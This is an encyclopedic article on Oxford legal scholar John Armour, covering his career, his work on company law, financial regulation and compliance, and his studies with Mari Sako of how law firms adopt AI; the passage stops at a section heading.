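# John Armour, Oxford professor of law and finance, and his work on AI

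## Education, academic posts and approach to law

John Armour (born in Nottingham in December 1971) is a British legal scholar who works on company law, corporate insolvency and financial regulation. He is Professor of Law and Finance at the University of Oxford, a fellow of Oriel College and, since October 2023, Dean of Oxford's Faculty of Law. He is known mainly for work unrelated to computers, but in the late 2010s he began to write about how law firms use artificial intelligence and what it means for companies and their directors.

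Companies build most AI systems and use a great many of them, so company law affects AI even if nobody had AI in mind when drafting it. It determines who may take decisions in a firm's name, whom the directors answer to, and who pays when the firm does damage and cannot cover the bill. Lawyers have also long treated the company as a person that can own property, sign contracts and be sued, although it has no mind and can act only through people. They therefore have a good deal of experience in holding such an entity to account. How far that experience applies to machines that take decisions is an open question, which company lawyers are well placed to address.

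### Posts and offices

Armour read law at Pembroke College, Oxford, where he took his BA in 1994 and the Bachelor of Civil Law (BCL), a postgraduate degree, in 1995. He then took a Master of Laws (LLM) at Yale Law School. He began teaching in his home city, as a lecturer at the University of Nottingham from 1996 to 2000, and spent another year there as Norton Rose Lecturer in Corporate and Financial Law. He was also a research fellow at the University of Cambridge's Centre for Business Research in 1999–2000. He moved to Cambridge in 2001 as a senior research fellow, became a lecturer in law in 2002 and a senior lecturer in 2005, and held a fellowship at the college Trinity Hall. The Centre for Business Research is interdisciplinary, according to the European Corporate Governance Institute's *Professor John Armour*, so he was working outside an ordinary law department long before he began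 researching AI.

Armour returned to Oxford on 1 July 2007 as its first Lovells Professor of Law and Finance. Lovells, a London law firm, had given the University £103,007. The chair became the Hogan Lovells Professorship in 2011, after the firm's merger. It is attached to Oriel College.

It is unclear whether the chair still has the Hogan Lovells name. Oriel College's profile, *John Armour*, uses it, but the schedule of professorships attached to Oxford University's *Council Regulations 3 of 2004* (2004), which the University last amended in August 2026, lists the post as "Professor of Law and Finance". The same schedule includes Herbert Smith, Freshfields and Allen & Overy professorships, so Oxford has not stopped naming chairs after law firms. The most likely explanation is that the Hogan Lovells name has lapsed, though it is unclear when or why, and that Oriel's profile is out of date.

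At Oxford, Armour was the first academic director of the master's degree in law and finance, and later the Faculty's Associate Dean for research students. As Associate Dean, he added elective courses in research methods, starting in 2019–20, to the single existing core course.

Armour became Dean of Oxford's Faculty of Law on 1 October 2023, succeeding Mindy Chen-Wishart. In his statement for the Faculty's *John Armour appointed Dean of the Faculty of Law*, he described it as a place for argument, where people come "to persuade, to be challenged, to develop judgement". Armour (2025), in *Dean's message to alumni*, thanked donors to a scholarship fund that had just brought in three new students. In January 2026 he welcomed Decock to his chair in Oxford University's *Wim Decock appointed as new Regius Professor of Civil Law* (2026). He was still Dean in September 2026, when applicants for a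 senior post with a fellowship at Wolfson College could put their questions to him. The following month the University announced a master's degree in a field close to his recent research, in *New Oxford MSc tackles the challenges of governing AI* (2026).

### Fellowships, journals and public bodies

The British Academy, the United Kingdom's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, elected Armour a fellow in July 2017. Its profile, *Professor John Armour FBA*, gives his field as "Law's role in facilitating and regulating business activity", with particular emphasis on combining legal and economic analysis, both within one country and in comparisons between several. "Facilitating and regulating" fairly describes company law as he treats it, since the same rules make it easy for strangers to pool their money in a business and are meant to stop some of them from cheating the others.

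He is also a fellow and research member of the European Corporate Governance Institute, which brings together scholars who study how companies are run. Its account of him also emphasises the combination of law and economics, and the effects of changes in company law, insolvency law and financial regulation on the real economy, meaning production, jobs and investment rather than prices on financial markets. The two fellowships are good evidence of his standing among company lawyers, but not much evidence about his writing on AI, most of which came after the Academy elected him.

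Armour is also an executive editor of two journals. The *Journal of Law, Finance and Accounting* reflects his audience better than the *Journal of Corporate Law Studies* does, because that audience includes many people who study finance and accounting and have no law degree.

He has also worked on policy projects for Britain's Department of Trade and Industry, Financial Services Authority (now the Financial Conduct Authority) and Insolvency Service, and for the Commonwealth Secretariat and the World Bank. From 2014 to 2019 he sat on the European Commission's Informal Company Law Expert Group. According to Saïd Business School's *John Armour*, the group's subjects included cross-border corporate transactions and the digitisation of company law, which covers such things as forming a company online. He was therefore advising on how company law should adapt to computers at about the time he turned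 to AI.

Armour has held many visiting posts, and the American ones probably matter most for his approach. He has taught or done research at Columbia Law School, the University of Pennsylvania Law School and the University of Chicago, where an economics research institute hosted him. He has also visited the Max Planck Institute for Comparative Private Law in Hamburg. He is a member of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and professors that publishes influential restatements of American law.

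### From a scientific family to the economics of law

Armour explained how he came to work this way in *John Armour*, an Oxford Faculty of Law interview from the pandemic. His father was a professor of applied mathematics at Nottingham, and he and his brother grew up playing on the campus. Both leaned towards mathematics and science at school, but Armour chose law because he wanted a profession rather than an academic career, which he now calls a "very poorly-informed view".

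Two things changed his mind. His tutors John Eekelaar, Sue Bright and Dan Prentice drew him into academic argument, and a summer of work placements put him off legal practice, or at least off practice as junior lawyers then experienced it. (He would come back to the way lawyers organise their work, as a researcher, when he led a large publicly funded project on AI in legal services.)

The decisive influence on Armour's approach was the economic analysis of law, which his teachers in the United States introduced him to. It studies how legal rules change people's incentives and costs. A traditional lawyer asks which rule applies to a dispute that has already happened and whether it fits with earlier cases, while an economist asks how people will behave once they know the rule. Insolvency law, one of Armour's own subjects, illustrates the difference. Suppose Parliament decides that when a company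 fails, its employees should get more of what is left and its bank less. After a failure, this is a question of fairness between two groups who have both lost money. But the rule also affects lending to healthy companies, because a bank that expects to recover less will charge more interest or lend less. Working out whether this second effect is large enough to outweigh the first requires data as well as legal reasoning.

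Armour told Oxford's Faculty of Law that this "struck a powerful chord with me", and that he has come to see his family's background in science as the reason social-scientific approaches attracted him. He moved from economic reasoning to empirical research, and most recently to applying the methods of computer science to law. He was looking back some twenty-five years, and people tend to find more of a plan in their past than there was at the time, but the dates fit his account. He went to Yale before he had held any teaching post, so his whole academic career came after the discovery he describes. This history also makes his turn to AI look less abrupt than it would for a lawyer who had spent those years reading cases.

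### The concepts his work relies on

Armour discusses agency costs, limited liability and externalities in nearly everything he has written on companies. A small business can illustrate all three. Suppose three friends each put £20,000 into a dry-cleaning company and hire a manager because none of them wants to run it.

Agency costs are the losses that arise when someone who acts for another, such as a manager for shareholders, pursues different interests. Suppose the manager wants a smarter van than the business needs. If she owned the whole company, she would pay for the van herself through lower profits and might decide against it. Instead, she drives it at the shareholders' expense. They can pay an accountant to check the books or offer her a share of the profits, but these remedies also cost money. Economists count that money as part of agency costs, along with any waste that remains.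 Shareholders therefore should not try to stop every abuse, because past a certain point the checking costs more than the waste it prevents.

Limited liability is the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. If the dry cleaner borrows £100,000 and fails with £30,000 left, the bank takes the £30,000 and loses the other £70,000. The friends lose their £60,000 but keep their houses. The bank knew the rule when it lent, and could have charged a higher interest rate or made the friends guarantee the loan personally, as banks often do with small companies. Without the rule, the business might not exist, since few people would put £20,000 into a company they do not run if its failure could cost them everything they own.

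An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in it. If the dry-cleaning company's solvent tank leaks into the ground, it pollutes the garden next door. Unlike the bank, the people who live there never agreed to anything and had no chance to ask for better terms.

The harder problems in company law arise when limited liability and externalities combine. Suppose the company has assets of £60,000 and no debts. There is a one in ten chance that the old tank will leak and do £200,000 of damage, and a new tank, which would remove the risk, costs £10,000. The expected damage is 0.1 × £200,000, or £20,000. That is twice the price of the tank, so anyone who counted all the costs would buy it. But even if a court orders the company to pay for all the damage, the friends can lose only the £60,000 in the company, so their expected loss is 0.1 × £60,000, or £6,000. That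 is less than the price of a new tank, so they do better to keep the old one.

Nobody in this example has broken a promise, and the manager may be serving her shareholders faithfully. A more loyal manager is worse for the neighbours, because she is more willing to save the £10,000. So a reform that lowers agency costs can leave outsiders worse off. Lawmakers could respond with measures such as compulsory insurance, safety rules for tanks, or personal liability for the people who took the decision. Each has drawbacks. Insurance, for instance, only helps if the insurer can tell a safe tank from an unsafe one.

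Machine learning comes from a different field altogether. It is computing in which the system derives its rules from data. Take the job of searching a pile of contracts for clauses that let the other side walk away if the company gets a new owner. With ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule, perhaps an instruction to flag every clause that contains the words "change of control". That works until a lawyer puts the same idea in other words. In supervised learning, the commonest form of machine learning when Armour began to study AI, people label the data first: lawyers go through some thousands of clauses and mark each one as a match or not. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside the system, over and over, until its output agrees with the lawyers' labels as closely as possible. (The language models behind today's chatbots start differently, by learning to predict the next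 word in great quantities of unlabelled text.)

The usual check is to hold back some of the labelled clauses and test the system on them. A good score is reassuring only if the next batch of contracts resembles the old one, and any mistakes the lawyers made in labelling will have gone into the training. Another difficulty matters a great deal to lawyers. If the system misses a clause and a client loses money as a result, nobody can point to a line of code as the faulty rule, because the system relies on a large set of numbers that no person chose individually.

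## His main works on corporate law and financial regulation

Armour wrote most of his best-known work with other people, many of them economists or lawyers who think like economists. Two of the books, *The Anatomy of Corporate Law* and *Principles of Financial Regulation*, explain the purpose of the rules for companies and financial markets. His articles on fines and directors' duties are about whether the rules give the people who run companies enough reason to obey the law. They often do not, partly because the usual ways of making managers serve shareholders do little for anyone else.

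### The same conflicts in different countries

Armour wrote the third edition of *The Anatomy of Corporate Law* (2017) with Reinier Kraakman, Henry Hansmann, Paul Davies, Luca Enriques, Gerard Hertig, Klaus Hopt, Hideki Kanda, Mariana Pargendler, Georg Ringe and Edward Rock. They start by observing that business companies look much the same in every large economy. A company is a legal person, its shareholders have limited liability and can sell their shares, and a board runs it on behalf of the people who put up the money. They argue that companies with these features run into the same conflicts everywhere, so every country's company law has to deal with those conflicts.

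One conflict is between managers and shareholders, and it causes the agency costs in the dry-cleaning example. Another is between majority and minority shareholders. Suppose a woman who owns 60% of a company sells the company a piece of land for £1 million more than the land is worth. She bears £600,000 of the loss as a shareholder but gains the full £1 million as the seller, so she comes out £400,000 ahead at the minority's expense. A third conflict is between the company and outsiders such as lenders, employees and customers, whom the shareholders may gain from exploiting.

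*The Anatomy of Corporate Law* compares the legal strategies that countries use against each conflict. Lawmakers can forbid a transaction, or set a loose standard such as fairness and leave judges to apply it. They can make companies disclose information before anyone invests, or let unhappy investors leave on fair terms. They can let shareholders appoint and dismiss directors or vote on major decisions. They can also change the decision-maker's motives, by giving the decision to somebody with nothing to gain from it or by encouraging pay that rises with the shareholders' returns.

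Shareholders in conflict with managers can remove directors more easily in Britain than in Delaware, the state where more than half of American public companies are incorporated. In a British public company, shareholders can remove a director at any time, without giving a reason, by a simple majority of the votes cast, and holders of 5% of the voting shares can make the board call a meeting for the purpose. Delaware lets a company divide its board into three groups and elect one group a year. Shareholders can then normally remove a director early only for misconduct or a similar cause, and they cannot call a special meeting unless the company's own rules allow it. A dissatisfied majority needs two annual meetings to take control of a nine-member board divided this way, because it can win only three seats at the first.

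The functional approach considers these rules together with whatever else restrains managers. A lawyer who compared only the rules would conclude that American shareholders are badly protected, but American companies rely more on independent directors, on paying executives in shares and on the threat of shareholder lawsuits, which are rare in Britain. It is right to compare the two countries' full sets of restraints, though evidence is needed to tell whether they work equally well.

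The main objection to this approach is that it makes the law look more purposeful than it is. Germany gives employees up to half the seats on large companies' supervisory boards because of a political settlement, not because anyone worked out that this was the most efficient way to protect workers. A scholar who expects every rule to have a function will nearly always find one. The reply is that functions give scholars a basis for comparing rules and need not explain the rules' origins. Armour and his co-authors accept that history, politics and patterns of share ownership shape company law.

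That reply seems right for comparison. It is weaker when the authors judge rules, because their measure is the total welfare of everyone a company affects. A reform that makes shareholders £10 million richer and employees £8 million poorer passes that test. Economically minded lawyers usually answer that taxes and employment law are better tools for sharing out the gains, but these help the employees only if a legislature uses them.

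### From market failures to financial rules

*Principles of Financial Regulation* (2016), which Armour wrote with Dan Awrey, Paul Davies, Luca Enriques, Jeffrey Gordon, Colin Mayer and Jennifer Payne, applies similar reasoning to banks and markets. The book begins with market failures, where free trading leaves people worse off than they need be. Sellers may know far more than buyers, a few firms may dominate a market, or an activity may affect outsiders (an externality). Useful information may also go unproduced because its producers can't charge everyone who benefits from it. The book also takes account of evidence that ordinary people make predictable mistakes with money, which affects the choice of rule. Honest disclosure may be enough for a professional investor, but a saver who will never read the document may need a ban on the worst products.

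Suppose a bank has made £100 million of sound loans, using £92 million from depositors and £8 million from shareholders. Everyone will be paid if the depositors wait. But if they all want their money this week, the bank has to sell the loans in a hurry, perhaps for 90p in the pound. That raises £90 million, and the last depositors in the queue lose £2 million. A depositor who expects others to withdraw therefore has a reason to withdraw first. The hurried sale also lowers the value of similar loans at other banks, an externality that depositors have no reason to consider.

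Deposit insurance removes the reason to rush to withdraw money, but insured depositors also stop caring what the bank does with it, and shareholders with limited liability can then take big risks with it. So regulators require shareholders to put in more of their own money. If shareholders provide £15 million and depositors £85 million, the bank can sell its assets in a hurry at a 15% loss and still repay every depositor. The same reasoning applies to any institution that promises instant withdrawals while holding assets it cannot sell quickly, whether or not it is legally a bank. American money market funds, which many investors had treated like bank accounts, suffered a run in September 2008. Armour and his co-authors therefore want rules to depend on what an institution does, because rules that apply only to firms called banks push the same business into other firms.

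Finding a market failure does not prove that a regulator can fix it, which is the weak point of any such derivation. Regulators usually know less than the firms they supervise, and their penalties may be too small to change behaviour.

### What a fine costs shareholders

In 2009 *The Times* likened fines from Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) to the quarterly phone bill. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) tested that view in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* by examining how a company's share price moved when news of a penalty came out. Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo work on finance, and the study applies standard financial economics to a legal question.

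Britain was a good place to study this question. During the years of the study, the FSA and the London Stock Exchange normally announced nothing until they had finished a case, then disclosed the misconduct and the penalty together. Private lawsuits hardly ever followed. In the United States, news of misconduct tends to come out over several years, through an investigation, a finding, a penalty and then private lawsuits, so it is hard to know which day's share price change to measure.

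The three authors collected all 341 enforcement announcements from January 2001 to January 2011 and kept the 83 that concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped 28 cases where the news had already come out, 7 where the amount of compensation was unclear, 3 where the company had changed hands and 5 where other news about the company appeared at the same time. That left 40, of which 29 involved financial companies.

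Their method, the event study, separates the effect of an announcement from the ordinary movement of the market. For each company they used 260 earlier trading days to estimate how its shares usually moved with the market. The abnormal return on a given day is

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

where β measures how strongly the share responds to the market and α is its average return when the market does not move. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market falls by 0.5%, the share should fall by 0.6%. If it falls by 2.6%, the abnormal return is −2%. The authors added up these returns from the day before the announcement to the day after, averaged them across companies, and subtracted the fine and any compensation. They call what remains the reputational loss.

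| Cases (averages, as % of company's market value) | Abnormal share-price change | Fine | Compensation | Change left after payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 cases | −1.68 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −1.41 |
| Harm to customers or investors (26) | −2.62 | 0.13 | 0.18 | −2.31 |
| Harm to third parties (14) | +0.24 | 0.19 | 0.00 | +0.43 |

For a company worth £1 billion, the average fall is £16.8 million, compared with a fine of £1.5 million and compensation of £1.2 million. The remaining £14.1 million is about nine times the fine, which is the study's best-known result. In their conclusion, the authors say it is nine times the fine and compensation combined, but by their figures it is only about five times.

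The difference between the two groups matters more than the average. Cases of harm to customers or investors included mis-selling mortgages and making late announcements to the stock market. Third-party cases included weak controls on money laundering, such as those for which the FSA fined Royal Bank of Scotland £750,000 in 2002. Fines were slightly larger in the third-party cases, yet share prices did not fall. This makes sense if the loss comes from people who expect worse treatment and so stop dealing with the company or demand better terms. Weak controls on money laundering give a bank's savers little reason to leave.

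An event study can show that investors changed their minds about a company's value when the news arrived, but not why. Armour and colleagues use "reputation" for whatever part of the loss the payments do not explain. Investors might instead have expected the company to lose the profits from its misconduct. To check, they compared misconduct that had clearly made money with failings that had not, such as poor protection of customers' data, and found no significant difference in the loss. With only 26 cases, though, the test could easily have missed a difference. Investors may also have been pricing in closer supervision or further scandals.

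The third-party result also rests on 14 cases, and its margin of error allows for a true fall of nearly 2%, so the study does not prove that such misconduct costs shareholders nothing. Restoring most of the excluded cases, for a total of 80, reduced the average fall to 0.92%, which was no longer significant on the standard test but was significant on a test less sensitive to extreme values. The contrast between customers and third parties kept the same direction throughout and agrees with most earlier American research, so it is probably real, though less precise than it looks in the table.

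In a VoxEU column, Armour and his co-authors concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties on companies that harm third parties. Such companies may pay only the fine, whereas the market also punishes those that cheat their customers.

### Why good faith is a weak duty

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, gave branch staff strong financial incentives to sell more products, and employees opened accounts that customers had never asked for. The bank paid about $575 million in fines and settlements and dismissed more than 5,000 people. If shareholders lose so much from such a scandal, the board should have had strong reason to prevent it. Armour, Jeffrey Gordon of Columbia Law School and Geeyoung Min addressed this puzzle in *Taking Compliance Seriously* (2020). They use "compliance" to mean the training, monitoring and discipline through which a company tries to keep its employees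 within the law.

Part of their answer concerns directors' oversight duty, which requires them to keep a working system for spotting legal and business problems and to act on its warnings. Until the 1990s, Delaware's courts let directors trust their staff unless something aroused suspicion. That changed with the 1996 *Caremark* decision, which arose from a health-care company's payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The judge, Chancellor William Allen, wrote that directors must make sure an information and reporting system exists. Without one, warning signs might never reach them.

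But Allen made directors liable only for a failure so complete that it showed a lack of good faith. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors breach the duty if they "utterly failed" to set up any system, or set one up and then consciously ignored it. The courts were lenient because a board usually knows better than a judge how much monitoring its business needs. As Armour, Garrett and colleagues (2020) point out in *Board Compliance*, the result is close to an on-off switch. A board that spends $1 million on a feeble programme is in much the same legal position as one that spends $20 million on a good one. *Caremark Compliance for the Next Twenty-Five Years* (Bird, 2021) likewise describes a long run of dismissed lawsuits.

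By 2019, the courts had begun to ask more of boards. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case against the directors of an ice-cream maker, Delaware's Supreme Court expected the board itself to monitor food safety because the whole business depended on it.

*Short-Changing Compliance* (Armour, Gordon and Min, 2018), the working paper behind the article, argues that paying executives in shares gives them a reason to neglect compliance. Misconduct often takes years to come to light, and by then a manager may have sold her shares. Share-based pay would still reward compliance if the share price rose as soon as a company invested in it, but companies publish almost nothing about their programmes, and Armour and his co-authors think managers have good reason to keep quiet.

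Suppose investors cannot tell risky companies from safe ones and think each equally likely. A risky company faces expected penalties of $50 million, which a $10 million programme would cut to $20 million. A safe company expects penalties of $5 million and needs no programme. The risky company should invest, since its total cost would fall from $50 million to $30 million. But if it announces the programme, investors realise that it is risky and take $30 million off its value. If it does nothing, they take off only $27.5 million, the average of $50 million and $5 million, so a manager who plans to sell her shares soon does better by not investing.

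Independent directors are supposed to correct this sort of short-sightedness. Since the mid-1990s, however, American companies have increasingly paid their directors in shares too, to make them take more interest in the business, and by 2018 shares made up most of directors' pay. Paying directors in shares was meant to reduce agency costs, but it weakened the board as a check on lawbreaking.

Armour and his two co-authors propose making directors liable for more than bad faith, but capping each director's liability at a proportionate part of their share-based pay. Directors would then lose money alongside shareholders when a compliance failure came to light. Without a cap, liability might deter good candidates or lead boards to spend far more on compliance than it is worth. Shareholders could adopt the scheme themselves, or judges could develop it. But someone would still have to decide after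 a scandal whether the compliance programme had been adequate, and there is little evidence about which programmes work.

This argument treats a penalty as a price that makes a company take account of the harm it causes. Delaware law, however, requires directors to try in good faith to have the company obey the law, even when breaking it would be profitable. The two views can be compatible in practice, since financial penalties could reinforce a moral duty that courts hardly ever enforce.

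### Which boards have compliance committees

*Board Compliance*, by Armour, Gordon, Min and Brandon Garrett of Duke University, is a study of 6,372 American public companies from 2004 to 2017. Companies do not disclose what they spend on compliance, but they have to name their board committees, so the four counted any committee with "compliance" in its name. This included renamed audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts.

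Only 4.85% of the companies had one by 2017. The accounting firm PwC had put the figure at 20% a year earlier, but it had surveyed executives around the world. Most of them were compliance professionals, who were likely to work for companies that already took compliance seriously.

Companies that had faced federal enforcement in the previous three years were much more likely to have a committee. Only five of the 329 settlements and plea agreements that the authors could read required one, but many required a bigger compliance programme, and boards seem to have set up committees to oversee the extra work. Boards apparently learned little from the prosecution of other companies in their industry, since a high industry prosecution rate made no significant difference to whether a company had a committee. Prosecutors had pursued 3 of the 24 aircraft companies, the highest rate of any industry,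 and none of the 24 had a committee.

A company was more likely to have a committee if one of its directors also sat on another board that had one. Armour and colleagues infer that directors who have seen such committees at work think well of them, and that boards learn from these directors. This is plausible, but a company already planning a committee might also recruit directors with experience of one.

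Having a compliance committee is only a rough sign of how seriously a board takes the law. Many boards leave compliance to the audit committee, and some act firmly without a standing compliance committee. When the online lender LendingClub discovered improper loan sales in 2016, its board quickly removed the chief executive and investigated, but it never created such a committee. The written terms of compliance committees do give them more specific tasks than audit committees usually have. The study did not test whether companies with these committees break the law less often, so it gives only modest support to the authors' suggestion that regulators might require them in health care, pharmaceuticals and finance.

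The authors also suggest larger boards, because independent directors work part-time and time spent on compliance leaves them less for the business. Investors tend to prefer small boards because studies have linked them to higher share prices, but a board that suits one company's shareholders may be too small to protect everyone else. Big investment funds own shares in thousands of companies, so when one company breaks the law, some of the damage may fall on others in their portfolios. That gives the funds a reason to ask for bigger boards, although their returns will not reflect damage to people who own no shares.

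## The turn to AI and the studies of law firms with Mari Sako

Armour came to AI through company law. In 2018 he and three Oxford colleagues, Luca Enriques, Ariel Ezrachi and John Vella, published a paper in the British Academy's journal. They considered how corporate, competition and tax law could encourage companies to develop technology that is useful to society while limiting the harm it does to others.

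His next project, "Unlocking the Potential of AI for English Law", was about lawyers themselves. He led it from 2019 to 2021, and it brought together Oxford researchers in law, economics, management, education and computer science. UK Research and Innovation, the public body that funds British research, paid for it from a fund for new kinds of service industry. Armour also worked with two of the team's computer scientists, Alina Petrova and Thomas Lukasiewicz, on software that finds the result of an appeal in the text of an American court's judgment.

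The University of Oxford's *Growth in AI tech for the legal profession is improving how the legal sector operates* says the project aimed to find out how constraints on using AI in legal services could be relaxed safely. The project therefore started from the view that lawyers should be using more AI. Its partners included the law firm Slaughter and May, which owned a stake in Luminance, a maker of contract-review software. Such partners can give researchers access that outsiders rarely get, but they also have an interest in the results.

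Mari Sako, professor of management studies at Oxford's Saïd Business School, led the research on law firms' business models with Armour. She had already written about business models in general and professional firms that send work to outside suppliers or cheaper countries. Armour brought his knowledge of how partnerships and companies raise money, make decisions and reward the people who work in them.

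### Contract review, from the task to the firm

Armour and Sako (2020), in *AI-Enabled Business Models in Legal Services*, begin with tasks, because software takes over tasks and most jobs combine several. For example, a company that wants to buy a rival may have to search the rival's 10,000 contracts for clauses that a change of owner would trigger. Armour and Sako divide such work into six steps. People define the problem, choose and test a model, and prepare the data, which includes labelling examples. The model then searches the contracts. Finally, people check the results and explain them to the client.

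Only the search is automated, but it used to take up most of the hours, and junior lawyers and paralegals lose that work. The senior lawyer still advises the buyer, and can do more of this because she gets the results sooner. Setting up and checking the system also creates new work, much of which requires skills that lawyers don't have.

Whether the software is worth using depends mainly on volume. Suppose having someone read a contract costs £40. Training the software costs £60,000, and after that each contract costs £10 to process and check. The software saves £30 a contract, so it pays for itself after 2,000 contracts. Reviewing all 10,000 with the software costs £160,000 instead of £400,000. But for a purchase with only 500 contracts, the software would cost £65,000 and human readers £20,000.

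Armour and Sako therefore expected AI to spread first among large firms with corporate clients. They expected people to keep doing one-off work, because machine learning needed earlier examples. They also expected people to keep dealing with clients, because the systems of the time were poor at judging how someone would take an ambiguous remark.

The second level is the business model, meaning how a firm meets its customers' needs and makes money from doing so. Armour and Sako describe one traditional model and three new ones. In contract review they would look like this:

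| Business model | What the client buys | Usual charge | What the profit depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advisory | Advice on what the clauses mean for the purchase | Hourly fee | Lawyers' reputation, and the number of juniors per partner |
| Legal operations | The finished review | Fixed fee | Running the process efficiently |
| Legal technology | Software for doing the review | Subscription or licence | Copyright, patents and the software platform |
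| Consulting | Advice on setting up a review system | Hourly fee | Knowledge of legal processes and technology |

The third level is the form of organisation. Most large law firms are partnerships, in which the senior lawyers own the firm, share its profits and take major decisions together. This suits the advisory model. Partners have good reason to check their juniors' work, since their own reputations depend on it, and they can usually agree because they have had similar training.

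Partnership suits the legal operations and legal technology models less well, partly because partners share profits only until they retire. Suppose 100 partners consider spending £10 million on a system that will bring in £3 million a year for six years. Leaving interest aside, the firm would gain £8 million. But each partner gives up £100,000 now and gets back £30,000 a year, so one who retires after three years loses £10,000 and may well vote against it. A company shareholder who left after three years could sell her shares at a price that reflected the profits still to come.

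Companies can also offer shares to data scientists and project managers, who have no obvious route to becoming partners in a law firm. Armour and Sako conclude that companies suit legal operations and legal technology better than partnerships do. They are less sure about consulting, which, like legal advice, is tailored to the client and billed by the hour.

A firm can mix these models. *Augmented Lawyering* (2020), Armour, Parnham and Sako's slides on their early findings, describes a law firm that reviews contracts with software licensed from a supplier. The firm's lawyers train the software, and most of the technical staff work for the supplier. This is cheap at first, but the firm depends on the supplier, which might raise its prices or start selling directly to the firm's clients. Some law firms have bought shares in their suppliers, apparently to guard against this.

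DWF, a British law firm, went much further and listed on the London Stock Exchange in March 2019. Its law partnership became a subsidiary of a public company that could raise money from investors and pay staff of any background in shares. A private equity firm bought DWF in 2023 and took it off the exchange, but the business still had outside owners.

### Staff as a bigger obstacle than money

Armour and Sako had reasoned that partnerships would struggle to raise money and recruit the right people. Richard Parnham, a researcher at Saïd Business School, joined them to find out what happened in practice. *Augmented Lawyering*, a 2021 draft and the main paper from this work, reports 52 interviews of about an hour each, held between January 2019 and July 2020. Its list of interviewees has 54 entries: 32 people at eight law firms, 18 at five alternative legal service providers (businesses outside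 the traditional profession that sell services such as contract review), and four in one company's legal department.

The interviews gave little support to the argument, made by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and others, that the partnership structure leaves law firms too little money for technology. The firms had hundreds of partners and could borrow, and most bought or licensed software rather than developing it. Their difficulty was in assembling multidisciplinary teams of lawyers and other specialists, such as data scientists and project managers.

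Armour and colleagues use the example of a lawsuit to show why the mixture matters. Suppose 10,000 of a million emails are relevant to the case. A system that marks every email as irrelevant is right about 990,000 of them, so it is 99% accurate but useless. A better measure is recall, the share of relevant emails that the system finds, which here is zero. A data scientist would know to measure recall, but a lawyer is needed to judge whether finding 90% of the relevant emails is good enough for this case.

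Law firms found such specialists hard to recruit. One interviewee said that young software talent would rather join "a cool software company". Firms could train their own lawyers instead, but another interviewee asked, "Why would you turn a brilliant lawyer into a mediocre coder?" A lawyer who took up technology might also harm her chances of becoming a partner, since many firms judge candidates by the fees they bring in.

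The law firms were also slow to plan. Individual departments chose software for their own needs, and it often did not work with the firm's other systems. The company's legal department had instead drawn up a five-year plan, which began with how it would collect and store data. Its staff analysed what users needed before buying anything.

Armour and colleagues acknowledge that most organisations would talk to them only if they thought their use of AI had gone well. This matters for the finding about money, because a firm that could not afford AI would not have been in the sample. The alternative providers said that outside investment had helped them take risks, and the company's lawyers found it hard to get a budget for legal technology. So the interviews show only that a shortage of money was not what held back large, rich law firms. The comparison with companies' own legal departments is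 weaker still, since it seems to rest on four people at one company.

*Lawtech* (2023), a book chapter by Sako and Armour, compares lawyers for large companies with lawyers for individuals and small businesses. They conclude that staffing and scattered data hold back the first group, while money and the limits of the technology hold back the second. American lawyers in the second group, who typically work alone, billed an average of only 1.6 hours a day and took in about $105,000 a year before expenses. The 100 highest-earning American firms took in about $823,000 per lawyer in 2012. So the finding that staff matter more than money applies to lawyers for large companies, but not to the lawyers most people turn to in a divorce or a dispute with a landlord.

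### What the survey found

The three researchers also surveyed solicitors in England and Wales with the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, between November 2019 and January 2020. They received 353 valid responses: 236 from law firms, 99 from in-house legal departments and 18 from elsewhere. Nearly half of the respondents (48%) used AI for at least one purpose. The most common use was legal research (27%), followed by due diligence, which means checking a business before a purchase (16%). Only 10% used AI to analyse contracts in other settings.

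These figures probably overstate how much solicitors used AI. Fewer than 3.5% of those invited replied, and lawyers interested in technology are more likely to answer questions about it. The researchers also sent the survey to the Law Society's technology committee and advertised it on social media. Their definition of AI included older software that follows rules written by people.

Their first hypothesis was that AI use goes together with working in multidisciplinary teams. Of the 97 respondents who worked with other specialists every day, 65 (67%) used AI. Of the 230 who worked only with lawyers and paralegals, 98 (43%) did. A gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

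The odds of using AI, meaning the number of people who use it divided by the number who don't, were 65 ÷ 32, or about 2.0, in the first group and 98 ÷ 132, or about 0.74, in the second. That is 2.7 times as high in the first group. After the researchers adjusted for experience, training, career plans, type of employer and use of other software, the odds were still about 2.4 times as high, with a margin of error from roughly 1.4 to 4.1.

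The survey cannot show that the teams caused the use of AI. A firm might hire data scientists because it has bought an AI system, and Armour and colleagues say the influence probably runs both ways. Another factor, such as the size of the employer, might also cause both. Large firms can afford both software and specialists, and the analysis did not adjust for size.

The evidence on partnerships is much weaker. About 28% of respondents in law firms worked in multidisciplinary teams, compared with 35% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including how many kinds of ordinary software each lawyer used. In the fullest analysis, law-firm lawyers' odds of working in such a team were about 0.55 times those of other lawyers, but the margin of error was 0.31 to 0.98, so the true difference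 could be tiny.

A more basic problem is that the researchers asked respondents whether they worked for a law firm, not whether the firm was a partnership, and most of the lawyers in the comparison group worked in-house. An in-house lawyer at a supermarket chain has colleagues from many professions no matter who owns the business. To isolate the effect of ownership, the researchers would have had to compare partnerships with companies that do the same legal work, but only 12 respondents worked for the alternative business structures that English law now allows.

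Armour and colleagues also write in their introduction that lawyers in partnerships were significantly less likely to use AI, and repeat this in *Augmented Lawyering*, a University of Oxford Faculty of Law blog post. Their own analysis does not support this, because the difference between law firms and other employers is small and not statistically significant once they allow for teamwork. A breakdown by task in *AI-assisted lawtech* (Parnham, Sako and Armour, 2021) shows that law-firm lawyers used AI more than in-house lawyers for contract analysis (10% to 8%) and due diligence (18% to 12%), but less for legal research. The interviews suggest that partnerships may well be worse at building and running AI systems, but the survey does not show that their lawyers use AI less.

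### Why large firms remain partnerships

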